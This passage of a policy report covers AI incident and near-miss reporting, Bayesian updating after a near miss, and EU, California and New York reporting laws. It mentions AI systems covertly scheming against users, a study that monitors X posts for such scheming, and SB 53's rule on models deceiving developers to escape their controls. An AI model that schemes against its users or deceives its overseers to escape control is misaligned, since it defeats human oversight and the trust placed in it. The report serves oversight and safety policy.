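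Researchers had foreseen the risk that AI systems would covertly work against their users' wishes, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a monitor built to detect it. The monitor searches posts on the social network X for signs of such behaviour. Most of the posts come from technically skilled people who saw something dramatic. Developers bound by confidentiality may not post, and other users may not recognise what they have seen. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but nobody outside the AI companies can say by how much.

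Experts can also supply missing estimates of how much people use a system. Under the method Mengesha and colleagues propose, analysts use direct measurements where they exist and combine partial sources where they don't. If both fail, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts can't agree, the analysts don't classify the risk. This is a good rule because it keeps analysts from making confident statements about danger based on weak guesses about use.

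Near misses are the most useful events for a panel to request, because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Other industries already collect them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, single out the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others can report their own mistakes. People trust the system because NASA, which runs it for the aviation regulator, can't punish airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. Wei and Heim advise against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to penalise them, because the fear of a fine discourages voluntary reports.

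Voluntary reports have their own biases. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites evidence that voluntary reports in US aviation rise after accidents, and that pilots in Greece withhold reports because they fear blame. More near-miss reports could therefore reflect more danger, a recent accident in the news, or a company where staff feel safe to speak.

In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 70% and 91% of experts agreed, depending on the risk, that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help.

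### Updating an estimate after a near miss

Suppose a country lets AI agents run its power grid, and a panel estimates the risk that they will cause a week-long national blackout within five years. (All the numbers here are invented.) The panel thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents share a hidden flaw. If they do, the risk of the blackout is 10%, and if they don't, it is 1%. The overall estimate is

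(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 2.8%

A few months later, an agent starts disconnecting substations for no good reason, and an engineer cuts it off in time. The panel had judged that such a near miss would have a 60% chance of happening in the first year if the flaw existed, and a 15% chance if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the flaw:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

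The estimated risk of the blackout rises to

(0.50 × 10%) + (0.50 × 1%) = 5.5%

The near miss was four times as likely with the flaw as without it, so it multiplied the odds of the flaw by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. If it had been equally likely either way, the odds would have stayed at 1:4, however frightening the near miss was.

A first year without a reported near miss would have lowered the probability of the flaw to about 11% and the risk of the blackout to 1.9%. But this assumes that the panel hears about every near miss. If grid operators report only a third of them, the chance of a report is 20% with the flaw and 5% without it. A report is still four times as likely with the flaw, so it still raises the risk of the blackout to 5.5%. Poor reporting mainly weakens the evidence from a year without reports, which now lowers the risk only from 2.8% to 2.6%.

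The panel should also check whether two reports are separate pieces of evidence. Twenty articles about one near miss count as one. Given what the panel believes about the flaw, a second near miss independent of the first would raise the flaw's probability from 50% to 80%. If both near misses came from the same faulty software update, the second would raise it much less.

The hardest number to estimate is the 15% chance of a near miss when the risk is low. Panels should write it down in advance, because after an alarming event it is tempting to conclude that a safe system could never have produced it.

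### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evidence from both incidents and foresight. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must take serious incidents and near misses into account when they draw up their list of systemic risks. They must then write scenarios for each risk they identify and build on those scenarios when they model it, so incidents have to inform the foresight work. The code also lists incident databases, forecasts and expert panels among other optional sources of information.

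Signatories must also report serious incidents to the authorities. They have two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports can include near misses as background, but a developer that has had only near misses doesn't have to file a report.

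The code doesn't require developers to report the early warning signs that their scenarios identify. Outside panels may also learn little from the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports about general-purpose models and about other high-risk AI systems go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 law requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) puts the deadline at 15 days after discovery, and Brookings adds that it falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Most of the incidents covered involve death, injury or a catastrophe. But developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, even if no one is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and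 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Researchers had warned of such deception long before the law passed, so foresight has shaped what companies must report.

Every three months, developers must also send the same office assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The office therefore receives both risk forecasts and incident reports. But the law doesn't require a developer to revise its assessment after an incident, or the office to check whether earlier assessments predicted it. Developers set their own criteria for updating their safety frameworks.

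New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report incidents. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, and it appears to leave the same gap between those frameworks and the incident reports. The shorter deadline helps in an emergency, but the first report will probably contain less about causes, so a panel would also need the findings of the later investigation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires developers to publish their incident reports.

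In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor supports starting with security incidents, because companies and governments already share information about software vulnerabilities and have less reason to fear lawsuits over it. Starting there would be easier to agree on but would leave out many of the accidents and near misses that panels most need to see.

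Even with better reporting, outsiders could not calculate the rate of incidents, because neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to publish how much people use their models. By contrast, California requires self-driving car companies to report their mileage as well as their collisions.
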